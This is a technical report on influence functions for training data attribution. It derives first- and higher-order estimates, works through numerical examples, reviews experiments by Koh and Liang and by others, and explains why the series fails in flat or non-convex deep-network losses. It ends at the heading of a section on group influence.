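# Higher-order influence functions, and why first-order estimates are fragile in large deep networks

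## What an influence function estimates and how the first-order formula arises

In machine learning, an influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find the observations that most affect a fitted regression, and researchers applied it to neural networks in 2017. Influence functions are one method of training data attribution, which scores each training example by its effect on a chosen model output, such as the loss on a test image. Engineers use these scores to look for mislabeled or poisoned examples and to decide which data to keep.

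The scores are meant to show which training examples made the model give a prediction, and what it would have predicted without them. The direct way to find out is to delete an example, retrain and compare the outputs. The change in output is the *removal effect* of the example, or of the group if several are deleted together. For a single example, it is usually called *leave-one-out*. For a set of 55,000 images, the single deletions alone require 55,000 retrainings. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) note in *TRAK* that methods which retrain on random subsets and then fit scores to the results may still need tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models. An influence function avoids retraining by using derivatives at the parameters produced by a single training run.

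### From reweighting to a formula

Write $z_1,\dots,z_n$ for the training examples, each an input with its label, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$. Empirical risk minimization means choosing the parameters that make the average training loss as small as possible:

$$R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta),\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta R(\theta).$$

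Deleting an example is an abrupt change, and the trick is to make it gradual. Put a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ on one example $z$ and minimize again:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\big[R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)\big].$$

At $\varepsilon=0$, the minimizer is the original model. At $\varepsilon=-1/n$, the added term cancels $z$'s contribution to the average, so the minimizer is the model trained without $z$. Both models lie on the curve that the minimizer follows as $\varepsilon$ varies, and the tangent at the original model gives an estimate of the model trained without $z$.

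Finding the tangent requires the gradient, the Hessian and a Taylor series. The gradient, written $\nabla$, is the vector of a function's slopes, one for each parameter. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how fast each slope changes as each parameter changes, and so how sharply the loss surface curves. A Taylor series approximates a function near a point by its value there plus terms in the first, second and higher powers of the distance from that point.

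At a minimum the gradient is zero, and this holds for every small $\varepsilon$:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\varepsilon))=0.$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\varepsilon$, which appears both in front of the second term and inside $\hat\theta(\varepsilon)$:

$$\big[\nabla^2R(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta(\varepsilon))\big]\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\varepsilon))=0.$$

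Setting $\varepsilon=0$ leaves only the Hessian of the training loss, $H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$, in the bracket. Solving for the derivative gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) derives the same expression by expanding the stationarity condition and dropping terms above first order in $\varepsilon$. The inverse Hessian converts the gradient of the loss on $z$ into a change in the parameters. This change is large in directions where the training loss is nearly flat, because moving the parameters that way barely raises the loss on the rest of the data.

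The chain rule then carries the change in parameters over to the loss on a test example:

$$\mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})=\frac{dL(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta(\varepsilon))}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

With $\varepsilon=-1/n$, the estimated removal effect is $-\tfrac1n\,\mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})$. Any other differentiable output can replace the test loss. The hardest part to compute is the inverse-Hessian-vector product $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$, which requires one linear solve per test example. Each training example then requires a gradient and a dot product.

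Signs cause much confusion in this literature, so this report uses one convention throughout. Influence is the derivative of the output with respect to the training example's weight, and a removal effect is the output after the example is removed minus the output before. A training example that helps on a test point therefore has a negative influence on the test loss and a positive removal effect. Park and colleagues write the influence score without the minus sign, so readers need to check the sign before comparing scores across papers.

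A small example shows how good the approximation is. The model is a single number $\theta$, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with the loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$. The minimizer is the mean, 4, and $H=1$. Deleting the 10 moves the mean to 2.5, a change of −1.5. The gradient at the deleted point is $4-10=-6$, so the derivative is $+6$ and the estimated change is $-6/5=-1.2$. The estimate is a fifth too small because the deleted point contributed a fifth of the total curvature (its *leverage*), while the formula still divides by the curvature of all five points. For a test point at 5, the loss actually rises by 2.625, against an estimate of 1.2. Most of that gap arises because the test loss curves upward, while the chain rule uses only its slope at $\theta=4$. Deleting one point in five is a drastic change. In a set of 55,000, a typical example has far less leverage, and deleting it moves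 the parameters much less.

The term "second-order" has two meanings here. The formula contains second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, so people sometimes call it a second-order method, and Koh and Liang compute it with what they call second-order optimization techniques. In what follows, *order* means the highest power of the change in the training weights that the series keeps. The formula above is therefore first-order, even though it contains the Hessian. A second-order estimate adds the term in $\varepsilon^2$, which involves third derivatives of the loss.

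### Where the formula comes from, and what it assumes

Statisticians had the formula long before anyone trained a deep network. Frank Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) treats essentially the first derivative of an estimator, with the estimator viewed as a function of the whole data distribution. Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, restate the definition from Hampel's later work: mix a share $\varepsilon$ of a single point $z$ into the distribution $\mathcal D$, and take the rate at which the estimate $T$ moves,

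$$\mathrm{IF}(z;T,\mathcal D)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)\mathcal D+\varepsilon\delta_z\big)-T(\mathcal D)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\delta_z$ is a distribution with all its mass on $z$. Hampel's mixture takes weight away from the other data to keep the total at one, whereas the derivation above only adds weight. At an exact minimum this makes no difference, since the average gradient there is zero. Singh and colleagues also point out that the influence function is the leading term of a longer expansion, named after von Mises, and that statisticians have used its higher terms. They keep the leading term because it usually dominates and because neural networks make anything more hard to compute.

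In regression, influence functions served as a diagnostic tool. *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1980) used an empirical version to assess single cases and groups of cases, with data from Florida cloud-seeding experiments as an example. Koh and Liang cite Cook and Weisberg's book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), for the formula. Datasets of that period were tiny by present standards (24 observations and 10 parameters in one case), so analysts could often compute the exact answer and had less need to rely on the approximation.

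A parallel line of work starts from the jackknife, which refits an estimator with each observation left out in turn. The *infinitesimal jackknife*, which goes back to a 1972 memorandum by Jaeckel, replaces the refits with a derivative. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2020), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, give a modern version that covers any reweighting of the data, including the deletion of several examples at once. They also state the conditions the approximation needs and bound its error when those conditions hold.

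The needs are these. Training must have reached a minimum, and the minimum must be unique, or else "the model trained without $z$" does not name any one model. The Hessian must be invertible, and at a minimum that means positive definite: the loss curves upward in every direction. The change in weights must be small. Under these conditions and some further smoothness and boundedness requirements, Giordano and colleagues prove that the distance between the estimated and the true parameters is at most

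$$2\,C_{\mathrm{op}}^2\,C_{\mathrm{IJ}}\,\delta^2 .$$

Here $\delta$ bounds how far the reweighting shifts the average gradient and the average Hessian, $C_{\mathrm{op}}$ bounds the size of the inverse Hessian, and $C_{\mathrm{IJ}}$ grows with the number of parameters, the rate at which the Hessian changes, and $C_{\mathrm{op}}$. The bound is quadratic in $\delta$, as expected from a series cut after its first term, so halving $\delta$ reduces the bound to a quarter. Halving the curvature of the flattest direction doubles $C_{\mathrm{op}}$ and raises the bound by a factor of between four and eight. The theorem also applies only while $\delta$ stays below a threshold that shrinks as $C_{\mathrm{op}}$ grows. This is a worst-case bound and real errors may be much smaller, but it suggests that small perturbations need care when the loss has flat directions, because the inverse Hessian can amplify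 the effect of deleting even a small fraction of the data.

Deep networks meet few of these conditions. Their loss functions have many minima, and engineers usually stop training before reaching one. Their Hessians are also typically rank deficient, as Singh and colleagues remark, so $H^{-1}$ does not exist unless one adds a term to $H$.

### What Koh and Liang tested

Koh and Liang knew that these assumptions can fail, and tested whether the formula would still be accurate. They started with a case where the loss is convex and the assumptions hold, logistic regression on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The model had 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images. They took a test image that the model had misclassified and picked the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They then retrained the model without each of those images in turn and compared the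 actual change in test loss with the estimate. The two matched closely. A randomized way of computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product, which needs less computation, was almost as accurate.

The test relevant to deep learning used a convolutional network, a type built for images, with only 2,616 parameters. Koh and Liang kept it that small, and used a tenth of MNIST, because they had to retrain it repeatedly. After 500,000 iterations the network had still not converged (another 500,000 reduced the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12), and its Hessian was not positive definite. To make the Hessian usable, they added a *damping* term, 0.01 times the identity matrix. For each of the 100 most influential training images, they deleted the image and trained the existing network for another 30,000 steps. Predicted and actual changes in test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

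They also offered a partial explanation. Near a minimum but not at it, a Newton step (a jump to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation) is the sum of a part due to the remaining gradient and a part due to the reweighted example. To first order, the gradient part is the same for every example, and the influence formula captures the other part. So unfinished training need not invalidate comparisons between examples, provided the parameters are close enough to a minimum for the quadratic approximation to hold.

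Another experiment used a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a kink. The plain formula badly overestimated the effects of deleting training points. Computing influence on a slightly smoothed version of the loss, at the same trained weights, brought the correlation with retraining to 0.95.

Koh and Liang's paper understandably encouraged people to use influence functions on deep networks. Its abstract says the approximations can still provide valuable information on models "where the theory breaks down", and its introduction says the estimates remain accurate as convexity and differentiability degrade. The algorithm needs only gradients and products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much compute as an ordinary training computation, so it is practical to run on a model with millions of parameters. The applications also looked like deep learning.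 In the most striking one, an imperceptible change to a single training image flipped the prediction of an Inception network, a large image classifier, on 335 of 591 test images.

The evidence was narrower than that reception suggested. In the Inception experiments, Koh and Liang trained only the top layer and froze the rest, which makes the trained part a logistic regression on fixed features, with a convex loss. Their hospital-readmission and spam-filtering examples were also logistic regressions. Their only evidence for non-convex training therefore came from one network with 2,616 parameters. The comparison for that network used only the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence, and selecting extremes tends to raise a correlation. It also used *warm-start retraining*, which continues from the existing parameters and so keeps the new model close to the old one, where a local approximation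 is most likely to be accurate. These limits don't invalidate the 0.86, but it describes small, damped, local changes to a small model, and the later experiments that found influence estimates fragile changed these conditions. Koh and Liang left the effect of removing a whole subpopulation as an open question, because influence functions depend on the model not changing too much.

### Measuring agreement with retraining

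Most disputes about influence functions are about correlations, and the type of correlation matters. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of predicted and actual effects fall along a straight line. Spearman correlation is the same quantity computed on the ranks of the values, so it measures only how well the two orderings agree. Neither depends on overall scale. If every estimate were a tenth of the true effect, both correlations would equal 1. Neither would reveal an error like the missing fifth in the worked example if the same fifth were missing for every training example, and a higher-order correction that fixed the error would not raise either correlation.

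The standard measure today is the *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced. To compute it, one draws $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training set, each containing a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, and trains a model on each. For a given test example, the predicted output of the model trained on $S_j$ is the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in $S_j$. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the actual outputs across the $M$ subsets, averaged over many test examples. For influence functions, adding up the scores follows from the derivation, because to first order in the training weights, the effect of changing many weights is the sum of the separate effects. But with $\alpha$ at one half, every retraining drops half of the data, which is far from an infinitesimal $\varepsilon$. A good leave-one-out correlation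 therefore does not guarantee a good LDS, or vice versa.

Computing the score takes many training runs. Two runs on the same subset give different outputs when the initialization or batch order differs, so researchers usually train several models per subset and average their outputs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets, which requires 100 retrainings per random seed.

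Averaging over a few seeds leaves some noise, which pulls the score toward zero. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show that with $R$ runs per subset, the Pearson version of the score equals its noise-free value divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. They estimate $\lambda$ at 3.43 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, at 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task, and at 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. A flawless attribution method would therefore score about 0.48 on CIFAR-10 with one run per subset and about 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, it would score about 0.85 and 0.96. A raw LDS of 0.4 can thus be close to the best possible score in one experiment and mediocre in another.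 The choice between the Pearson and Spearman versions matters much less. Across 220 settings, they found that the two differed by about 0.02 at most.

The LDS is more limited for higher-order estimates because it reduces every method to a sum of individual scores, which can't represent two examples mattering more or less together than they do apart. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows this with datamodels, which are functions fitted to predict a model's output from the list of examples or groups in its training set. On a task with eight training groups, replacing the nonlinear datamodels' direct predictions with summed individual scores lowered the rank correlation for every nonlinear family in the comparison. A second-order influence estimate for a group includes these joint effects, so a fair test has to correlate its prediction for the whole group with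 the result of retraining. The test also has to compare magnitudes, since a rank correlation stays the same under any increasing transformation of the predictions.

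## Adding higher-order terms to the series

The first-order estimate follows the tangent to the curve $\hat\theta(\varepsilon)$, so it misses how the curve bends. The next term of the Taylor series measures this bend, and we find it by differentiating once more.

### The second derivative of the parameters

Write $\theta'$ and $\theta''$ for the first and second derivatives of the parameters at $\varepsilon=0$, and $H_z=\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)$ for the Hessian of the loss on the reweighted example alone. Differentiating the stationarity condition a second time and then setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives

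$$\theta''=-H^{-1}\Big(\nabla^3R[\theta',\theta']+2H_z\,\theta'\Big).$$

Here $\nabla^3R$ is the array of third derivatives of the training loss. Applying it twice to $\theta'$ gives a vector that measures how the curvature changes as the parameters move along $\theta'$.

The term $2H_z\theta'$ comes from the reweighted example $z$, and its factor of 2 counts two effects of equal size. The gradient of the loss on $z$ changes as the parameters move, and the total curvature, which limits that movement, changes with the weight on $z$. The term is therefore the first correction for the leverage of $z$.

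The term $\nabla^3R[\theta',\theta']$ depends on all the training data and corrects for the change in curvature between the old parameters and the new ones. A linear model with squared error has the same curvature everywhere, so the term is zero. In a neural network the term is generally nonzero, even with squared error, because the network's output is not linear in its parameters.

Putting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ into the series gives the second-order estimate of the model trained without $z$:

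$$\hat\theta_{-z}\approx\hat\theta-\frac1n\,\theta'+\frac1{2n^2}\,\theta''.$$

The second correction carries a plus sign, because $(-1/n)^2$ is positive.

The test loss needs a second-order term of its own. Write $f(\theta)=L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)$. Applying the chain rule twice gives

$$f(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))\approx f(\hat\theta)+\varepsilon\,\nabla f^\top\theta'+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\Big(\nabla f^\top\theta''+\theta'^\top\,\nabla^2\!f\;\theta'\Big).$$

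The last piece contains the Hessian of the test loss. It would remain even if the parameters moved in a straight line, because the test loss curves along that line.

In the earlier example of fitting a mean to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the curvature of the test loss matters more than $\theta''$ does. Deleting the 10 gives $\theta'=6$ and $\theta''=-12$, so adding the second-order term changes the estimated shift in the mean from −1.2 to −1.44, compared with a true shift of −1.5. For the test point at 5, the second-order terms increase the estimated rise in loss from 1.2 to 2.16, compared with a true rise of 2.625. The curvature of the test loss accounts for 0.72 of the added 0.96, and $\theta''$ accounts for the other 0.24.

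Some derivations omit the test-loss term. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive influence at several orders for groups of examples but expand the test loss only to first order, arguing that the shift in the parameters typically captures the dominant second-order effects. In the example of the mean, the same shortcut would give 1.44 instead of 2.16. When the estimated parameters are available, it is simpler to evaluate the test loss at them than to expand it. At the second-order estimate of the mean, 2.56, the loss has risen by 2.48.

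### A regression to check by hand

Suppose we fit the model $y=\theta x$ with loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta x)^2$ to four copies of the point $(1,1)$ and one of $(2,6)$. The least-squares slope is $\sum xy/\sum x^2=16/8=2$. Without $(2,6)$ it is $4/4=1$, so the true change in slope from removing that point is −1.

The curvature of the average loss is the average of $x^2$, which is $8/5=1.6$. At the last point, the gradient is $-x(y-\theta x)=-2(6-4)=-4$ and the curvature is $x^2=4$. The two derivatives are therefore

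$$\theta'=\frac{4}{1.6}=2.5,\qquad \theta''=-\frac{2\times4\times2.5}{1.6}=-12.5.$$

Deleting the point corresponds to $\varepsilon=-0.2$. The first-order estimate of the change is $-0.2\times2.5=-0.5$, half the true value of −1. The second-order term adds $\tfrac12(0.04)(-12.5)=-0.25$, which brings the estimate to −0.75. The third-order term adds −0.125, which brings it to −0.875, so each added term halves the remaining error.

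The exact curve explains the pattern. With extra weight $\varepsilon$ on the last point, the stationarity condition is a linear equation in $\theta$, and solving it gives

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon)-\hat\theta=\frac{4\varepsilon}{1.6+4\varepsilon}=\frac{2.5\,\varepsilon}{1+2.5\,\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon=-0.2$ this equals $-0.5/(1-0.5)$, the sum of the geometric series $-0.5\,(1+0.5+0.25+\dots)$. The ratio 0.5 is the leverage of the deleted point, which contributes 4 of the total curvature of 8. In any one-parameter least-squares problem, stopping the series at order $k$ gives a fraction $1-h^k$ of the true change, where $h$ is the leverage of the deleted data.

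| Leverage $h$ | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 10 | Order needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 96% | 99.2% | over 99.99% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 99.9% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 19% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 44 |

The higher-order terms are most useful in the middle rows. At a leverage of 0.01, the first-order estimate is already almost exact. At 0.9, the first-order estimate recovers a tenth of the effect, the second-order estimate recovers less than a fifth, and reaching 99% takes 44 orders. For a quadratic loss, a single solve with the curvature of the remaining data (a Newton step) gives the sum of the whole series, so there is no need to add the terms one by one.

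The leverage of a typical deletion depends on the model and on the size of the deletion. In ordinary linear regression, the leverages of the examples add up to the number of parameters, so their average is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 100 coefficients and 55,000 examples, the average is about 0.002. As the number of parameters approaches the number of examples, the average approaches 1, and even single deletions fall in the bottom row of the table. Deep networks often have more parameters than training examples. Regularization lowers the leverages, so counting parameters overstates the danger, but one example in a large dataset may still have substantial leverage.

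Large deletions have high leverage in any model. A random half of the data supplies about half of the curvature in any direction that many examples share, so with a quadratic loss, the first-order estimate of the effect of deleting it is about half the true size. The linear datamodeling score is a rank correlation, so this error would not affect it.

### When the curvature changes

The third-derivative term is zero in linear least squares but not in a Poisson model of counts. A Poisson model with fitted rate $e^\theta$ has the loss $e^\theta-x\theta$, and the best $\theta$ is the logarithm of the mean count. If the counts are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, deleting the 10 moves the best $\theta$ from $\log 4$ to $\log 2.5$, a change of −0.470.

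The first-order estimate is −0.3. The second-order term adds −0.105, of which −0.06 comes from the curvature of the deleted example and −0.045 from the third derivatives of the training loss. The total is −0.405.

Many derivations drop the third and higher derivatives at every order to save work. In this example, doing so makes the series geometric again, with ratio 0.2, and it converges to −0.375. That limit is further from the true value than the sum of the first two terms of the full series. The error is easy to miss because the terms of the simplified series shrink fast and the series converges.

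Leverage is a poor guide to convergence here as well. The deleted count has a leverage of 0.2, but the terms of the full series eventually shrink by only about half at each order. Moving the parameters changes the curvature, and the series must also account for that change.

### From the second order to any order

Differentiating a third time gives

$$\theta'''=-H^{-1}\Big(\nabla^4R[\theta',\theta',\theta']+3\,\nabla^3R[\theta',\theta'']+3\,\nabla^3L(z,\hat\theta)[\theta',\theta']+3H_z\,\theta''\Big).$$

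The only parameter derivatives in the bracket are ones already computed at earlier orders, and the matrix in front is still $H^{-1}$. Computing each further derivative takes one more solve with the same Hessian, applied to a longer expression.

Debruyne, Hubert and Suykens (2008), in *Model Selection in Kernel Based Regression using the Influence Function*, worked out such a recursion for kernel regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training points. They used it to estimate the leave-one-out error, so that they could choose settings such as regularization strength without refitting the model once per example. When the third derivative of the loss is zero, each order follows from the previous one through multiplication by the smoother matrix, which turns the training labels into fitted values. The $i$-th diagonal entry of that matrix is the leverage of example $i$.

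For squared error, Debruyne and colleagues improve on stopping after $k$ terms by approximating the rest of the series. The off-diagonal entries in their recursion shrink by a factor of $n-1$ at every step, so they set these entries to zero beyond the $k$-th term. They then sum the rest as a geometric series by dividing the last term they keep by one minus the leverage. They warn that for general smooth losses the number of terms grows rapidly, because every derivative of the loss contributes.

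Their setup also keeps the total weight of the data at one, so deleting an example corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/(n-1)$. In the five-point regression, this gives −0.625 at first order and −0.859 at second order, compared with −0.5 and −0.75 for the plain series. Both series converge to −1. The second-order estimate therefore depends on how the weights change.

*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) extends the infinitesimal jackknife to any order and any smooth loss. Like the first-order version, the extension applies to any reweighting of the data. It expands the series along the straight line from the original weights to the new ones.

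The recursion is practical because the higher orders reuse the Hessian factorization from the first. In the first-order paper, Giordano and colleagues say that factorizing a dense Hessian with $D$ parameters takes on the order of $D^3$ operations. After that, each new set of weights takes about as much computation as one matrix-vector multiplication. A model with a few thousand parameters therefore needs the large computation only once, and each further solve takes far less.

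The bracket still contains third and higher derivatives, whose arrays would be far too large to store. For the 2,616-parameter network that Koh and Liang tested, the array of third derivatives has about 18 billion entries. Giordano, Jordan and Broderick avoid building these arrays by using forward-mode automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program and computes the rate of change in one chosen direction along with the value. Nesting the procedure gives second and higher rates of change. To get $\nabla^3R[\theta',\theta']$, the software differentiates the gradient of the training loss twice in the direction $\theta'$.

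Their main theorem bounds the error of the order-$k$ estimate by a constant times $\delta^{k+1}$, where $\delta$ again limits how far the reweighting shifts the averages in the calculation. Halving $\delta$ therefore cuts the second-order bound to an eighth. The conditions resemble those of the first-order theorem, with smoothness and boundedness extended to every derivative the series uses.

For leave-one-out, Giordano and colleagues show that $\delta$ falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ if the gradients and Hessians are bounded only in mean square, and at least as fast as $1/n$ if each is bounded individually. If the higher derivatives behave the same way, the error of the order-$k$ estimate falls as $n^{-(k+1)/2}$ in the first case and as $n^{-(k+1)}$ in the second. In the second case, the effect of deleting one example is of order $1/n$, so with 10,000 examples the first-order estimate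 would have a relative error of about one in ten thousand, and few people would need a second term.

The theorem holds for a fixed order as $\delta$ shrinks. It doesn't guarantee that adding higher-order terms will help at a given $\delta$, because the constant can grow with the order. The first-order paper included tests on simulated and real data, but Giordano, Jordan and Broderick's higher-order paper has no experiments and leaves them to future work. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) also note this in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, and derive higher-order terms of their own by a different expansion.

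### Higher orders in a neural network

Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Discriminative Jackknife*, put the series to work on neural networks. Their aim was to attach confidence intervals to the predictions of a regression network after training. (They call the terms "higher-order influence functions", a name that semiparametric statistics uses for a different construction, which removes bias from estimates of population quantities.)

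The method needs the parameters of every leave-one-out model, $\hat\theta_{-i}$. For each training example $i$, it computes the error that the model trained without $i$ makes on $i$, and that model's prediction at the new input $x$. Adding each error to the corresponding prediction gives $n$ upper values, and subtracting it gives $n$ lower values. The interval runs between suitable quantiles of the two sets. The errors are the same for every $x$, so the interval's width can vary with $x$ only because deleting examples shifts the predictions differently at different inputs.

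Computing this exactly would require $n$ retrainings. Alaa and van der Schaar instead approximate each $\hat\theta_{-i}$ by putting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ into the series and stopping at order $m$. They compute the terms recursively without forming the inverse Hessian. To apply the inverse Hessian to a vector $w$, they start from $w$, then repeatedly multiply the current vector by the identity minus a Hessian estimated on a sample and add $w$. This scheme converges when the eigenvalues of the Hessian lie between 0 and 2. If they are all positive, rescaling the loss can bring them into this range. They also approximate the higher derivatives one coordinate at a time. The total computation grows in proportion to the number of examples, the number of parameters and the order $m$, which they identify as the method's main limitation.

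It is hard to tell from the paper which estimate the experiments used. The second-order formula in the main text keeps the term in $H_z$ and drops the third derivatives, while the appendix derivation keeps both. In the Poisson example, the dropped term was 43% of the second-order correction. The printed algorithm also subtracts the correction at every order, but at $\varepsilon=-1/n$ the even orders should be added, as they are in the appendix. In the five-point regression, where the true slope is 1, the printed algorithm would give 1.75 at second order, which is worse than the first-order estimate of 1.5. The code may well have used the right sign.

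The networks were small, with two layers and 100 hidden units. In the synthetic task, the network learned $y=x^3$ plus noise, in one experiment from only 100 training points. The comparison between orders consists of two plots from this task, with most of the training inputs near zero. The interval had the same width everywhere with only first-order terms, but adding second-order terms made it widen away from zero, where the data are sparse and the model should be less certain.

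Alaa and van der Schaar interpret this as a benefit of the second-order terms, and it may be one, but the first-order formula doesn't require a constant width. In the five-point regression, the first-order estimate of the change in the prediction at $x$ is $-0.5x$, which already grows with $x$. A flat band suggests that the first-order shifts were too small to be visible beside the errors, or that something went wrong in computing them. Comparing the shifts with those of retrained models would have shown which explanation was right.

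On four standard regression datasets, with a target coverage of 90%, the intervals contained the true value for 93.8% to 99.8% of test points. Deep ensembles, which measure uncertainty by the disagreement among several trained networks, reached at most 23.6%. The intervals did well, but this is only indirect evidence about the influence estimates, because an interval will cover the truth even when the leave-one-out shifts are wrong if the errors on held-out points are large enough. The paper's theorem guarantees coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$ for a target of $1-\alpha$, or at least 80% for a 90% target, but only for the infinite series.

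According to the paper, second-order terms were sufficient to estimate the parameters of the retrained models accurately, but it includes no comparison with retrained models to support that. Retraining a network of this size 100 times to check would have taken little computing power.

The conditions for the series may also not have held. A network with one input and a single hidden layer of 100 units has about 300 parameters, including bias terms. With squared error, most of the curvature near a good fit comes from how the network's outputs at the training points change with its parameters, and 100 points can produce this curvature in at most 100 directions. The other directions are probably flat or nearly flat.

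### What each order costs, and where the series fails

For one chosen deletion, the second-order estimate takes two solves and the first-order estimate takes one. The gap is much wider when ranking a whole training set. The first-order method needs only one solve per test example, but the second-order formula multiplies $\theta'$ by $H_z$ and by the Hessian of the test loss, so every training example needs its own solve. Ranking 55,000 training images for one test example therefore takes 55,000 solves instead of one. This may be tolerable with a factorized Hessian, but it usually isn't in a large network, where each solve is a long iterative computation.

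At second order, individual scores also can't be summed to give the estimate for a group. That estimate contains products between members, so each new group needs a fresh calculation. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) objects that second- and higher-order approximations "sacrifice linearity and efficiency". These approximations are better suited to estimating the effect of a few particular deletions than to searching through all possible ones.

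Adding higher-order terms makes sense only while the series converges, and a Taylor series converges only within a certain distance of its starting point, called its radius of convergence. In the five-point regression, the exact change, $2.5\varepsilon/(1+2.5\varepsilon)$, diverges at $\varepsilon=-0.4$, where the last point has a weight of −1 and its negative curvature cancels the positive curvature of the other four. Although no one would train a model with that weighting, it still limits the radius to 0.4 for both positive and negative $\varepsilon$.

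Adding two more copies of $(2,6)$, instead of deleting the existing one, corresponds to $\varepsilon=+0.4$. The new slope is 2.5, an increase of 0.5, and the problem is well behaved. Although all the derivatives are correct, the successive estimates of the increase alternate between 1 and 0 and never settle on 0.5. With a third extra copy, the estimates swing more and more widely.

When a single point is deleted from a convex least-squares problem and the solution remains unique, the series always converges, because the point's leverage is below 1. Non-convex training has no such guarantee. If the deleted examples contributed upward curvature to the loss in some direction, the loss on the remaining data may curve downward there, and each new term can then be larger than the last. Retraining may also move the model to a different minimum, which no number of terms will locate, because the series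 describes only how the old minimum moves. Nor can the series account for distant kinks in the loss, such as those produced by ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input), because derivatives at the trained parameters contain no information about them.

The series cannot be constructed when the Hessian is singular, so the question of convergence does not arise. Suppose a model has one parameter and its training loss is $\theta^4/4$, which has its minimum at zero and no curvature there. If an example whose loss has slope 1 is given extra weight $\varepsilon$, the minimizer becomes $-\varepsilon^{1/3}$. Increasing the weight by one millionth from zero moves the minimizer by one hundredth. The minimizer's derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is infinite at $\varepsilon=0$, so it has no series in powers of $\varepsilon$ to which higher-order terms could be added.

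Such flat directions are normal in deep networks, which is why *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses damped approximations of the Hessian. When the curvature is small but not zero, the series exists, but its higher-order terms are the most sensitive to the small curvature. The first-order term contains the inverse Hessian once. The third-derivative part of the second-order term contains it three times, once in front and once in each copy of $\theta'$. At third order the count rises to five. Halving the curvature of a flat direction therefore doubles the first-order term and can multiply the second-order term by eight and the third-order term by 32. This makes a longer series a poor choice for a model whose first-order estimates are unreliable because of weak curvature.

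Damping makes the solves possible but changes the sum of the series. Suppose we add 0.4 to the curvature of 1.6 at every solve in the five-point regression. The first-order estimate shrinks from −0.5 to −0.4, the ratio between terms falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the infinite series sums to −0.667 instead of the true change of −1. Unless the training loss included a penalty equivalent to the damping, adding higher orders only brings the estimate closer to −0.667.

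## Second-order influence for groups of training examples

Higher-order terms seldom matter for one example in a large dataset, because it has too little leverage, but they can matter for a group. People also often want to know the influence of a group, such as all the records from one laboratory batch or all the labels from one crowdworker.

Suppose we delete a group $U$ of $m$ examples, a share $p=m/n$ of the data. The first-order estimate adds the members' individual estimates, so it grows in proportion to $p$ if the members push the parameters the same way. The second-order term contains a product for every ordered pair of members, $m^2$ in all, and grows with $p^2$. If we delete one image out of 55,000, the second-order term is typically tens of thousands of times smaller than the first-order term, but if we delete a quarter of the data, it may be only four times smaller.

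Only $m$ of those products pair an example with itself. The rest are interactions between different examples, which a sum of individual scores leaves out, so the sum can be wrong even when every score is exact. In the five-point regression, deleting any one of the four copies of $(1,1)$ raises the slope by 0.143. Four such effects add up to 0.571, but deleting all four copies together raises the slope by 1, because when only one is deleted, the other three still hold the slope down.

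### How well summed first-order scores do

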